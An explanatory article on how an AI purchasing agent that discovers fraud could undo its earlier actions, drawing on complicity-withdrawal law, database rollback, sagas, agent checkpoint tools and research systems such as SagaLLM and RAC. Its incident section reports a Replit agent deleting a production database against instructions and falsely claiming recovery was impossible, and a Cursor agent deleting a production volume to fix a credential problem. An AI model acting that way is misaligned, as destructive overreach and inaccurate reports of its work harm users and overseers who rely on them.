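# Undoing an AI agent's earlier help: rollback, compensating transactions and revocation, and their limits

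## What undoing earlier help requires

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on a computer, such as by editing files, updating databases, sending email, spending money and running code. It acts on the instructions of a person or organization, called its principal. Sometimes the agent discovers only partway through a job that the principal is doing something wrong. If the agent stops, it gives no further help, but its earlier help, meaning whatever it has already done that makes the wrongdoing easier, remains in place and may be all the principal needed.

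Criminal lawyers have long asked when a helper who changes his mind stops being an accomplice, and database engineers have long worked on how to undo work that a computer has already recorded. Most of the practical tools come from database engineering and the payments industry. Rollback returns a system to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an old one without restoring the exact past, as a refund offsets a charge. Revocation ends a permission, key or token so that nobody can use it from then on. Banks and exchanges also have procedures for recalling payments and cancelling trades. These work until finality, the point after which a reversal needs the other side's consent or an outside authority.

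All of these tools work best early. An action commits when it becomes durable or visible to others, and after that nobody can simply discard it. External effects are even harder to undo. These are results outside the systems that the agent can restore by itself, such as a delivered message or a settled payment.

### A purchasing agent and a shell company

Take a company whose purchasing agent is software. On a manager's orders, the agent does seven things:

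1. It edits a supplier's file.
2. It adds the supplier to the company's vendor database.
3. It issues the supplier an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary password, valid for 24 hours.
4. It sells 1,000 units of an investment fund at $50 each.
5. It pays the supplier $8,000 by card and $40,000 by instant transfer.
6. It emails the supplier the bids of rival firms.
7. It deploys a script, a short program that approves the supplier's future invoices automatically.

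Three hours after step 3, with all seven steps done, the agent learns that the supplier is a shell company owned by the manager.

Suppose the agent now halts. The token works for another 21 hours. The script goes on approving invoices for as long as it runs. The shell company keeps its $48,000 and knows what its rivals bid, and anybody in the accounts department who looks it up finds an approved vendor. The manager may never need the agent again. (The manager is the principal here, although the money and the records belong to the company; whether the agent has the authority to reverse a manager's orders is a separate difficulty.)

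### When a helper's complicity ends

Complicity is criminal liability for helping somebody else commit a crime. Section 2.06 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) covers it. The Institute adopted this model statute in 1962, and by its foreword's count, it influenced thirty-four state codes. Under subsection (6)(c), a helper avoids liability if he ends his complicity before the crime is committed and either makes his help wholly ineffective, gives the police timely warning, or otherwise makes a "proper effort" to prevent the crime.

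Only the first of these is undoing in the strict sense, and it is judged by results. The help must be "wholly" neutralized, so a helper who has neutralized six contributions out of seven has not met the requirement, however hard he tried with the seventh. Warning the police and making a proper effort are judged by conduct, so either can excuse a helper even if the crime goes ahead.

*The State of New Hampshire v. Paul Formella* (2008), decided by the Supreme Court of New Hampshire under a state law that tracks the Code's wording, shows how much the first route demands. One afternoon in June 2007, Paul Formella, a high-school junior, went back to school with two friends to fetch books from their lockers. Inside they met some students who were about to steal mathematics exams from the third floor and wanted lookouts. Formella and his friends agreed to shout something like "did you get your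 math book?" up the stairs if anybody came. They went to the second floor, checked whether anyone was around, collected their books, and began to feel that they were doing wrong, so they left. They waited in the parking lot for five or ten minutes until the thieves came out, and then all of them shared the questions.

Formella argued on appeal that by leaving, he had made his help as a lookout ineffective. The judges agreed that he was no longer an effective lookout but upheld the conviction, because his promise to help had encouraged the thieves and they did not know he had left. Ending his complicity required an affirmative act, which could be telling the thieves he was withdrawing, discouraging them, or informing the custodians. He did not have to stop the theft, but he did have to show the thieves that he had withdrawn while they still had time to do the same.

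Justice Dalianis reached the same result in a separate opinion, relying on the commentary by the Code's drafters. In their view, what a helper must do depends on the help he gave. If he supplied weapons, he should have to recover them, not just announce that he is out. If he only encouraged the crime, "countermanding disapproval" may cancel the encouragement, provided that the others hear it in time to reconsider. Sometimes a helper can undo the effect of his help only by preventing the crime itself, which is why the drafters added the warning to the police. The official commentary on Hawaii's *Liability for conduct of another; exemption from complicity* likewise calls for more from someone who hands out arms than from someone who offers encouragement.

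Nearly everything the purchasing agent handed over falls on the weapons side of that line. The token grants access, the script approves invoices, and the money can be spent. If the agent told the manager that it would do no more work for him, it would be making the announcement that Formella failed to make, but that would not take back any of these things. The rival bids are harder to deal with because the agent cannot get them back by asking for them.

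Other jurisdictions vary in how much they require. Connecticut (2018) requires the helper to deprive his complicity wholly of effect and to show a complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose, while the model jury instruction in Illinois Courts' *Responsibility For Act Of Another* (2016) keeps the Code's three alternatives. Courts in Canada and New Zealand are less strict about results. According to Brookbanks's *The Defence of Withdrawal* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada in *R v Gauthier* (2013) required reasonable steps, in proportion to the person's part in the plan, either to neutralize that part or to prevent the crime. New Zealand's Supreme Court in *Ahsin v R* (2014) required a clear demonstration of withdrawal and "reasonable and sufficient steps". Brookbanks objects that a reasonable attempt may still be insufficient. The court did not explain whether that would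 mean the person made too little effort or used means that did not work.

The emailed bids fall into that gap. Even if an agent did everything in its power, the shell company would still know the numbers. Under *Ahsin*, the outcome would depend on how a judge read "sufficient". Under the Model Penal Code, the first route would be unavailable, but the agent could still give a prompt warning or make a proper effort, so in practice the two approaches are closer than their wording suggests.

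An older line of cases reached the opposite result from Formella. In *Hyde*, from 1672, three men rode out to commit highway robbery, and one of them turned off down another road and did not rejoin the others, who robbed somebody later that day. He was not an accomplice, though he seems to have told nobody that he was leaving. The UK Supreme Court drew on the case in *R v Jogee* (2016), where it observed that help can fade until it is "mere background" to the crime. Brookbanks builds on this to propose a second, separate defense, not yet settled law in New Zealand, in which the helper need not announce anything because his contribution is already spent. The proposal helps explain why the two silent departures ended differently. The exam thieves were still counting on their lookout, while the highwaymen, in the old account that *Jogee* adopted, had no reasonable expectation of support from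 the man who had gone. Digital help can also be spent, as when a token expires before anybody uses it, but a script that approves invoices keeps its full effect.

### Before the offense and after it

Every route in the Code requires the helper to act before the offense is committed. New Hampshire's judges cited authorities that require the helper to act even earlier, before the chain of events has become unstoppable. In New Zealand, under *Ahsin*, juries consider whether the defendant acted while it was still reasonably possible to undo the help or prevent the crime. In *R v Pink*, a New Zealand High Court decision that Brookbanks discusses, Justice Hammond observed that a crime such as attempt or conspiracy is complete once all its elements are present, and cannot then be "uncommitted".

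Undoing help after the offense is therefore repair, and it does not change what the helper was a party to when the crime took place. It may still be well worth doing, because the company would like its $40,000 back whatever a court calls the recovery, and its rivals' interests still matter even if the agent found out late.

In the purchasing case, the line between withdrawal and repair runs through the middle of the list, and its position depends on which offense a prosecutor has in mind. The theft of the $48,000 was probably complete once the payments reached the shell company, so getting the money back is repair. But the script could still approve more fraudulent invoices, and the shell company could still win contracts by using its rivals' prices. Removing the script or warning the company now would count as withdrawal from those later offenses. The same afternoon's work can include both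 withdrawal and repair, and the longer it is delayed, the more of it becomes repair.

Acting early is also not enough if the helper does too little. Formella wanted the trial court to establish exactly when he had left and when the theft took place. The appeal judges thought this pointless because, even if he had left in time, he had done nothing to counter the help he had already given.

### Rules for people, a proposal for agents

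These rules bind human beings. The Model Penal Code defines "person" to include natural persons and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, and software is none of these. A human clerk in the agent's place would not have been an accomplice during the seven steps either, because the Code requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offense, and the clerk would not have known there was one. The Code instead holds accountable anyone who, with the guilty state of mind the crime requires, causes an innocent person to carry out the criminal conduct. Here that would be the manager.

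Discovery does not by itself create a legal duty to undo anything. The Code punishes a failure to act only if the definition of the offense makes an omission enough or another law imposes a duty to act. For an agent that helped unknowingly, the withdrawal rule is therefore a standard borrowed by analogy. It is useful because it draws attention to how much of the help still works, while an engineer might check only that the agent has shut down.

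Whether agents should themselves be subject to such rules is an open question. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that they should. They observe that modern law always ultimately directs its commands at human beings, even when it regulates a corporation. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but not necessarily any rights, and requiring developers to build agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. They think the argument is strongest for agents that exercise government power. The paper leaves much open, including which laws should apply, though it ranks the central parts of criminal law among the most important.

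Complicity is a hard test for this idea because it depends on purpose, and many people doubt that software has purposes. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an intention may be largely a plan or disposition to act in ways that further some end, which a machine could have whether or not it has any inner experience. They add that although nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could perceive that somebody was about to use it for murder.

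The knife in that image acts before the harm is done. Refusal is the core of the proposal, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still define a law-following agent as one that refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Three hours in, the purchasing agent can refuse only the next instruction. A duty to go back and neutralize the first seven would go beyond refusal.

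Even the first step, treating AI agents as legal actors, is disputed. Some participants at an August 2025 workshop in Cambridge worried that it would draw attention away from the companies that build the systems. Others thought it did not go far enough, since fairly finding that an agent had broken a duty might require giving it some rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites Spain's category of entities without legal personality as an analogue in existing law.

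### Three kinds of action

Engineers have their own way of classifying which actions can be undone. The computer scientist Jim Gray's 1981 paper *The Transaction Concept* set out the theory of the transaction, a group of actions that a computer treats as a unit. Either all of them take effect and the transaction commits, or none of their effects survive and it aborts. Gray took the idea from contract law, where a deal binds everybody or nobody. Because some actions do not fit this model, he divided actions into three kinds.

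- Unprotected actions need no undoing. Writing to a temporary file is one.
- Protected actions are those that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts. Ordinary database operations belong here.
- Real actions cannot be undone once done. Gray's examples are operations on physical devices such as cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Gray also counted commitment itself as a real action, which matters more for software agents than his example of airplane wings. A database can discard a change while the transaction is open, but after the commit, only further transactions can alter the effects. If a worker was underpaid, for example, the remedy is another transaction that pays the difference. Gray called such later corrections compensating transactions.

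So an action's kind depends partly on when someone tries to undo it. The new entry in the vendor database was protected until it committed, and undoing it now takes a compensating transaction. The instant transfer is much like cash from a dispenser. Gray listed conventional message operations as protected, which makes sense while the system still holds the message and can drop it. But the rival bids are already in the shell company's inbox, so for the agent's purposes sending them was a real action. The agent may be able to disable both the token and the script, but it cannot undo a login or an approval that has already happened.

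Gray's division concerns whether the system can return to its earlier state, while the lawyers' test concerns whether the help still works. If the agent cancels the token before anyone uses it, that help no longer works, even though the agent has not erased the fact that it issued the token. Conversely, the agent could delete the vendor entry and restore the database exactly, but only after a colleague had seen the entry and signed a contract because of it. That signature is a dependent action, something another person or program did because they saw the result, and a formal test of a complete undo has to account for such actions.

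Gray illustrated the limit with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string as he entered the Labyrinth, killed the Minotaur, and followed the string back out. The string was his log, the record that lets a system retrace its steps. It let him undo his entry but not the killing, because the Minotaur was not a protected object.

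## Rollback to a saved state

An undo log lets a database retrace its steps, much as Theseus's string let him retrace his. Before a program changes a protected record, the database logs enough information to reverse the change. In Gray's design, each log entry contains the transaction's name, the time, the type of operation, the object, and the old and new values. It also points to the previous and next entries of the same transaction, so the database can find them all in order.

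Suppose a transaction changes a supplier's payment terms from 60 days to 30, and then to 7. The log has an entry for each change. To undo the transaction, the database uses the newer entry to restore 30, then the older one to restore 60. In the opposite order, it would leave the terms at 30 days instead of the original 60.

The computer may crash during the undo, so Gray required every undo step to be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same result as doing it once. The database checks a version number on the object and skips the step if it has already happened.

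Restoring a checkpoint is cruder, because it overwrites whatever is there now. Databases often combine the two methods by loading an old copy and replaying the log forwards to a chosen moment. The hosting company Railway, for example, offers ordinary backups, which restore a database to the time each backup ran, and "point-in-time recovery", which uses an archived log to restore it to any moment the archive covers. Point-in-time recovery helps when the damage happened between two backups.

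Rollback depends on the log having recorded the old value. If the log shows only that the terms are now "7 days", nobody can tell from it that they used to be 60. Someone then has to restore an older copy and lose whatever has changed since. Gray called Hansel and Gretel's trail of crumbs the first undo and redo log, and said a hungry bird caused the first log failure. He advised keeping the log on several storage devices that fail independently of each other.

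While a transaction is still open, the database hides its changes from other transactions, so undoing them doesn't affect anyone else. But if an agent discovers a fraud three hours after making its changes, it has already committed them, and other people may have built on them.

### When a restore is exact

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

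- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The actor already has the power to write that state back, without anybody else's intervention.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may hold a perfect record of the old state and still give the agent no right to put it back. (The conditions define one of the paper's five classes of reversibility.)

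An engineer can check the record and the access rights in advance, but no backup can show whether an outsider has seen the change. The condition that no outsider has seen it is also the closest to the complicity rule, because help that nobody received or used is the easiest to make "wholly" ineffective. Waghmare and Sufi state that their own software cannot prove that nobody was watching.

They then tested how well restoring works when other people keep working. In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some runs a later writer edited it too. There were four versions of the file, four scenarios and three recovery policies, for 48 observations. One policy restored the whole saved file unconditionally, and another restored it only if nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit. The last was a three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and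 the current file, and tries to take out the agent's changes while leaving everybody else's in. All four versions of the file gave the same results:

| After the agent's edit | Whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Somebody edits another paragraph | Later work erased | No restore; later work kept | Agent's edit removed; later work kept |
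| Somebody edits the same line | Later work erased | No restore; later work kept | No restore; later work kept |

In the remaining scenario, the system could not save the original, so it withheld the agent's edit altogether.

The merge succeeds when the two edits are in different places. When they overlap, the program cannot determine which words the later writer would have wanted without the agent's edit, so it leaves the file for a person to resolve. This is safe, but the agent's edit stays in the file until someone removes it.

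The other experiments used SQLite, a small database, and Git, which stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools through 16 scenarios with two sets of text each, making 32 observations.

After an ordinary Git commit, moving the branch back by one commit restored everything the experiment measured. But when another contributor had added a commit in the meantime, the same command removed that commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, in both trials. This happened because the command moves back one commit from the current tip of the branch, which was now the contributor's commit. The contributor's file remained on disk. A guard that checked the tip first blocked the undo, and the later commit survived. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files but lost the markers recording that a merge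 was under way.

In one SQLite case, an agent creates a table, someone else adds a row to it, and the agent then undoes its work by deleting the table. The database matches its starting state exactly, but the other person's row is gone. Anyone who judged the undo by comparing the database before and after would consider it a complete success.

Undoing updates to existing rows went better, provided someone had saved the old values. The SQLite tool committed each update before it returned, so the database's rollback command had no open transaction to undo. The experimenters instead used a conditional reverse update, which puts the old value back only if the agent's value is still there. It restored the row in both trials with no other writes and in both trials where someone had edited a different row. Where someone had changed the same row, it left the later value in place.

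Gray recognized this difficulty in 1981 and described a partial solution for numbers. Suppose stock stands at 100, an agent adds 20, and a colleague then takes out 5, leaving 115. Restoring the old value of 100 would erase the colleague's withdrawal. If the log records "plus 20" and the undo subtracts 20, the result is the correct stock of 95. This works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far the method would generalize, and it clearly does not cover a line of text that two people have rewritten.

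Waghmare and Sufi ran small experiments on made-up data, with scenarios chosen to probe particular claims. They had the writers take turns, so nobody wrote to a file while the undo was running. The experiments show that these failures exist but don't measure how common they are. I still expect the lost-work problem to matter a good deal in an office, where somebody could easily open the same file within three hours.

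### Restoring the agent is not restoring the world

Many agent frameworks also save checkpoints of the agent's conversation, memory and place in the task. If the agent crashes or makes a mistake, the framework restores it to an earlier checkpoint and lets it try again. This does not reverse what the agent has already done in other systems. If a bank has paid out $500 at the agent's request, restoring the agent to an earlier state does not bring the money back.

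Ordinary software has a well-tested safeguard against repeated requests. It attaches a unique reference to each request, and the server ignores any request whose reference it has already seen. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this relies on the caller sending the same request again, whereas a restored language model writes its request afresh. Even with randomness turned off, rounding differences in the graphics chips can change the words it produces. A repeated payment request may therefore carry a new reference, in which case the server treats it as a new payment.

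They tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a bank and other services, all simulated. The agent duplicated an action it had already committed in all 10 trials that restored a checkpoint, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. The test was small and used only one model, but the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or stale side effects in every one. None guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. They also cite a warning in Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit that rewinding does not undo external effects.

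Restoring an agent may also give it back a one-time approval it has already used, with no memory of having used it. In the tests, a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both of two attempts. Servers that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse. The record of used approvals therefore has to be kept outside the agent, where a restore cannot change it.

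ACRFence applies the same idea to actions in general. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call, with its details and the response. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and checking those that show the intention, such as the amount and the recipient. If the agent repeated an earlier request, ACRFence would return the recorded response without executing the call again (a replay). If the request was different, ACRFence would block it, show the earlier entry, and require somebody to start a new branch explicitly (a fork). It would also warn the agent before it reused a spent credential.

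Nobody had built this when the paper appeared, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be tricked. Even a perfect version would only stop a rollback from making things worse. In the purchasing case, it could prevent a second $40,000 transfer but would not recover the first from the shell company.

Rewinding an agent that has discovered wrongdoing also makes it forget the discovery. If the purchasing agent is returned to the moment before step 1, it will find the manager's order waiting, with no idea that the supplier is a shell company, and will probably start again. Some evidence from ordinary failures suggests the same problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35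 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated it. A language model made these judgments and no human checked a sample, so the exact split deserves some caution. Hardly any of the runs touched a shared or outside system, where restoring is hardest.

So an agent undoing its earlier help should restore the files and keep its memory. Whether it can do so depends on the product.

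### What coding agents' checkpoints cover

Anthropic's Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user instruction, and the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on the same software, the program backs up a file before its editing tools modify it. Rewinding deletes the files the agent created and restores the earlier content of those it modified.

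According to Anthropic's user documentation, checkpoints do not cover files that the agent changes through shell commands, typed instructions that can edit, move or delete almost anything on a computer. They also miss most edits by subagents, which are helper agents started by the main one, and normally miss changes made by people or other sessions. A rewind skips linked files, where two names or locations lead to the same content. The program keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to rely on Git for permanent history.

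An agent can often make the same change with its editing tool or with a shell command, but the rewind reverses only changes made with the editing tool. A user who wants to be able to undo an agent's work therefore has to know how the agent made each change, which is the kind of detail people use agents to avoid.

Other products' checkpoints cover different things. In Amazon's Kiro, checkpoints last only for the current session and leave out files outside the working directory. Replit, a service that builds and hosts apps, saves project files, settings, the agent's conversation and the contents of the database. But according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback restores the database only if the user ticks a box, and then only the development copy. Restoring the production database, which real customers use, requires a separate procedure.

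### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the agent and had told it to stop changing code. According to SaaStr's account, development and production shared a single database, which nobody on the team had realized.

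When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that rollback would not work (Fortune, 2025) and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. This was wrong, and Lemkin got the data back. Replit's checkpoints already saved both code and data, as its database supplier Neon had announced before the incident. Replit also promised in its introductory guide that a rollback would reverse "any database changes" (The Stack). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents, TechTarget reported. Replit now gives a published app its own production database, separate from the development one.

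For an agent trying to undo its help, the false report that the deletion couldn't be reversed may be more worrying than the deletion itself. If Lemkin had believed it, a reversible deletion would have become permanent in practice. An agent that says "I can't undo this" may be right or may be making it up, so somebody needs to check with the people who run the system.

That check can fail as well. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane, the company's founder, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. Railway stored a volume's backups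 in the volume itself, and its documentation stated that wiping the volume deleted them all. Gray advised against this arrangement for logs, because the same accident can destroy both the log and the data. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

He restored that, which returned PocketOS's database to its January state, and spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while customers arrived to collect their cars. The restore didn't affect outside systems, so the payment company Stripe went on billing people who had signed up in the last three months and were no longer in the database.

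The backups still existed. Giving Railway's side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, Abdelwahab wrote that the company had recovered the database with all its data, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post of 27 April, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway has since changed its system so that deletions requested by software wait 48 hours before they become final, as do those made through its website.

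Customers had little way of knowing that such a recovery was possible. Earlier that month, a Railway employee had told another customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that a deletion of the same kind was immediate and permanent.

A customer posting as docrocket-mad lost bookings and financial records to a destructive database command and, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked Railway for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. Railway declined because it could not reverse the command without backups that the customer had set up. It had safeguards against the deletion of a whole volume, but here the volume was intact and the database had run a valid command. Most of what an office agent does to a database also happens through valid commands on an intact volume, so a hosting company's disaster copies offer little protection.

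### The supplier's file

The purchasing agent's first step was to edit a supplier's file. Suppose it replaced the bank account number on one line. This edit is the easiest of the seven contributions to undo, but the agent still has to do some checking.

To undo its edit, the agent needs the old number. If it used an editing tool that saves a copy first, or if the file is in Git, it can get the number from there. If it used a shell command and nobody kept a copy, it may have to look for the number in an old invoice. It also needs permission to write to the file, which it had three hours ago and may still have.

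Then it should check whether anyone has changed the file since. If nobody has, it can restore the saved copy. If a colleague has added a telephone number further down, a three-way merge will remove the false account number and keep the colleague's addition, which restoring the whole file would delete. If the colleague has corrected the account number itself, the agent should leave the line alone and ask. In every case it should keep its own conversation history, because it learned there who owns the supplier.

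If nobody has read or used the false number before the restore, the restore removes all the help the edit gave and fully meets the Model Penal Code's requirement for this one contribution. But the agent itself may have used the number when it sent the $40,000. In that case, correcting the file would keep the next payment from going to the same account without recovering the $40,000.

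## Compensating transactions and sagas

To recover the $40,000, somebody has to make a second payment in the opposite direction, which is a compensating transaction. Garcia-Molina and Salem worked out in *SAGAS* (1987) how a computer could manage a series of these transactions.

Garcia-Molina and Salem were trying to fix a performance problem with long transactions. A database usually locks the records a transaction touches until it commits, so a transaction that takes hours can make others that need those records wait for hours. Long transactions also cause more deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a record the other has locked. In one analysis they cite, the frequency of deadlocks rises with the fourth power of a transaction's size.

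Their solution was to cut the long transaction into steps, T1 to Tn, that commit separately and release their locks at once. A programmer also writes a compensating transaction for each step, C1 for T1 and so on. They called the whole arrangement a saga. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run. Either every step finishes:

T1, T2, …, Tn

or, for some j from 0 to n − 1, the system compensates for the steps that finished, starting with the latest:

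T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Suppose a customer wants seats on five flights and the fourth booking fails. The system cancels the third booking, then the second, then the first. The last step of a saga has no compensating transaction (Cn), because the saga is complete once that step commits, and the guarantee doesn't cover undoing a complete saga.

To cancel a seat, the compensation subtracts one from the number of reservations rather than restoring the earlier number, because other people may have booked in the meantime. Gray's undo subtracted 20 from the stock in the same way. Those other people may also have acted on what they saw. According to the conference version of the paper, the system does not try to warn them. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, deliberately leave the effects of those people's actions in place.

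### Going back or going forward

When a failure interrupts a saga, the system can either compensate for the finished steps or complete the missing ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem called these backward and forward recovery.

Suppose a program has committed T1 and T2 and is halfway through T3 when it issues an "abort-saga" command. In backward recovery, the system first writes the command to its log, in case it crashes during the undo. It then rolls back T3 in the ordinary way, since T3 has not committed, and runs C2 and C1.

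Forward recovery needs a checkpoint of the running program, called a save-point, and a reliable copy of the code for the remaining steps. If the program saved its state after T2 and the computer crashed during T4, the system would roll back T4, run C3 to compensate for T3, and start again from T3. With a save-point before every step and no abort command, the system would never need compensations. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested this for jobs like calculating interest on every account in a bank, where each step will succeed if the system tries often enough.

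If an agent discovers that it has been helping with a fraud, completing the remaining steps would finish the fraud. It has to undo the earlier steps instead, so it needs a compensation for each one, including those that are hard to undo. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed compensating for a letter with a second letter explaining the problem, and for a check with a stop-payment message to the bank. They accepted that there may be no way to undo firing a missile.

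### What a compensation needs

To cancel a seat, a program needs the booking reference, which doesn't exist until the airline makes the booking. In the 1987 design, each step therefore ends by giving the system the name of its compensating program and that program's inputs, and the system logs both. The purchasing agent would have to save the token's identifier, the vendor's record number, the payment references and the supplier's old account number as it went along, because it might no longer be able to find them three hours later.

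Sometimes the reference needed to undo a step never arrives. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a service called Workflows for running multi-step programs. In *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau give the example of a step that fails after a payment provider takes the money but before the step can return the charge's number. Workflows therefore runs the failed step's compensation too, if the programmer has supplied one, and the programmer has to write it to handle a missing number.

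Compensations should also be idempotent, like the undo steps in Gray's log. Suppose a shop refunds a customer $80 and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The shop can't tell whether the refund went through, and if it sends another, the customer may get $160. Inside one database, the log shows which compensations have committed. A shop and its payment provider share no such log, so the shop relies on an idempotency key, a unique request reference that lets a server ignore repeats. In Cloudflare's sample code, the original payment and its reversal have separate keys.

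A compensation can also fail because of a bug, and running it again will probably produce the same error. The saga is then stuck, since the system can neither finish nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested keeping a second, differently written version of the compensation, or having a programmer repair the first by hand. They admitted that manual repair was inelegant but thought it practical, because a stuck saga holds no locks and other people can keep working.

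Cloudflare's service retries a failing compensation up to a set limit, then skips all the remaining ones. Kavitha and colleagues contrast this with hand-written code that alerts an engineer and moves on to the next compensation. An agent withdrawing its help should follow the hand-written version, so that a refused refund doesn't stop it from revoking the shell company's access token.

### SagaLLM: a model writes the compensations

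Programmers can write compensations in advance if they know what the steps will be, but agents often choose their next step only after seeing the result of the last one. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model write the compensations instead.

A person first settles the plan, such as a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for under $5,000. The model then divides the plan into bookings. For each one, it specifies an agent to make the booking, another to cancel it, and a log format that includes the confirmation number and cancellation policy. A separate validation agent checks every result against the requirements. If a check fails, the system cancels the affected bookings in reverse order of dependency and replans that part of the trip.

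SagaLLM can therefore begin an undo even if every booking succeeded, for instance because the total is over budget. But Chang and Geng require a failed saga to return the system to its starting state, which compensation cannot guarantee. Garcia-Molina and Salem had said that a compensation need not restore that state. Chang and Geng also leave formal verification of the model-written compensation code to future work.

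The SagaLLM experiments, from March 2025, used scheduling puzzles and did not involve cancelling anything with a real company. In one, a group of friends had to collect passengers, a gift and some clothes before a wedding, and at 1:00 pm an accident tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1, working without SagaLLM, produced a new plan in which a driver set off for the airport at 1:00, although the driver had already arrived there by 12:40. Newer models may not make this mistake, but an agent that loses track of what it has done could just as easily try to undo the wrong things. It therefore needs a record of its actions kept outside the conversation.

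### RAC: reversing the log

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, build their whole method on such a record. RAC sits between an agent and its tools, and the agent needs no plan made in advance. It works like this:

1. Before each tool call, RAC logs the tool's name and inputs and marks the call as pending.
2. If the call succeeds, RAC logs the result, marks the call as completed, and passes the result to the agent.
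3. If the call fails, RAC marks it as failed. If the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
4. If retrying doesn't work, RAC asks a language model for another tool that could do the job, and tries that.
5. If that fails too, RAC reads the log of completed actions, works out which depended on which, and puts the dependent ones first.
6. For each action, it looks up the compensating tool, fills in the inputs from the log, and runs it. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the confirmation reference from the logged booking. If a compensation fails, RAC stops and reports the error to the user.
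7. RAC adds an account of what happened to the agent's conversation, and the agent decides what to do next.

RAC also needs to identify which tool reverses which. A developer can list the pairs in the agent's settings, or a tool's maker can include them in the tool's description under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to match the tools. Perera and colleagues describe their recovery manager as deterministic, and fixed code does decide the order in which actions are undone. But in most of their tests, a language model chose the compensations and their inputs, so RAC still had part of the weakness they criticize in SagaLLM.

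Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent built in LangGraph, a widely used framework. They also tested the plain agent with added instructions for recovering from failures. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted every problem three times. Tau-squared-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. REALM-Bench consists of planning problems, to which they added three with failures not mentioned in the task description.

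| Test | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-squared-bench, airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Tau-squared-bench, retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Tau-squared-bench, telecom | 45% | not reported | 100% | 99% |
| Added: machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Added: machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
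| Added: third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

On tau-squared-bench, an agent could also succeed by declining a request, as long as it left no side effects. This matters most in the telecom tests, where RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM 2%.

On five of REALM-Bench's original problems, the plain agent succeeded every time, so the results are little evidence about compensation. They do show a large difference in time and token use. On one problem, RAC took 15 seconds and processed about 10,000 language-model tokens (fragments of text, unrelated to access tokens), while SagaLLM took 646 seconds and processed 250,000. On another, one of the paper's tables lists three successes out of three for RAC, and a second table lists one out of three.

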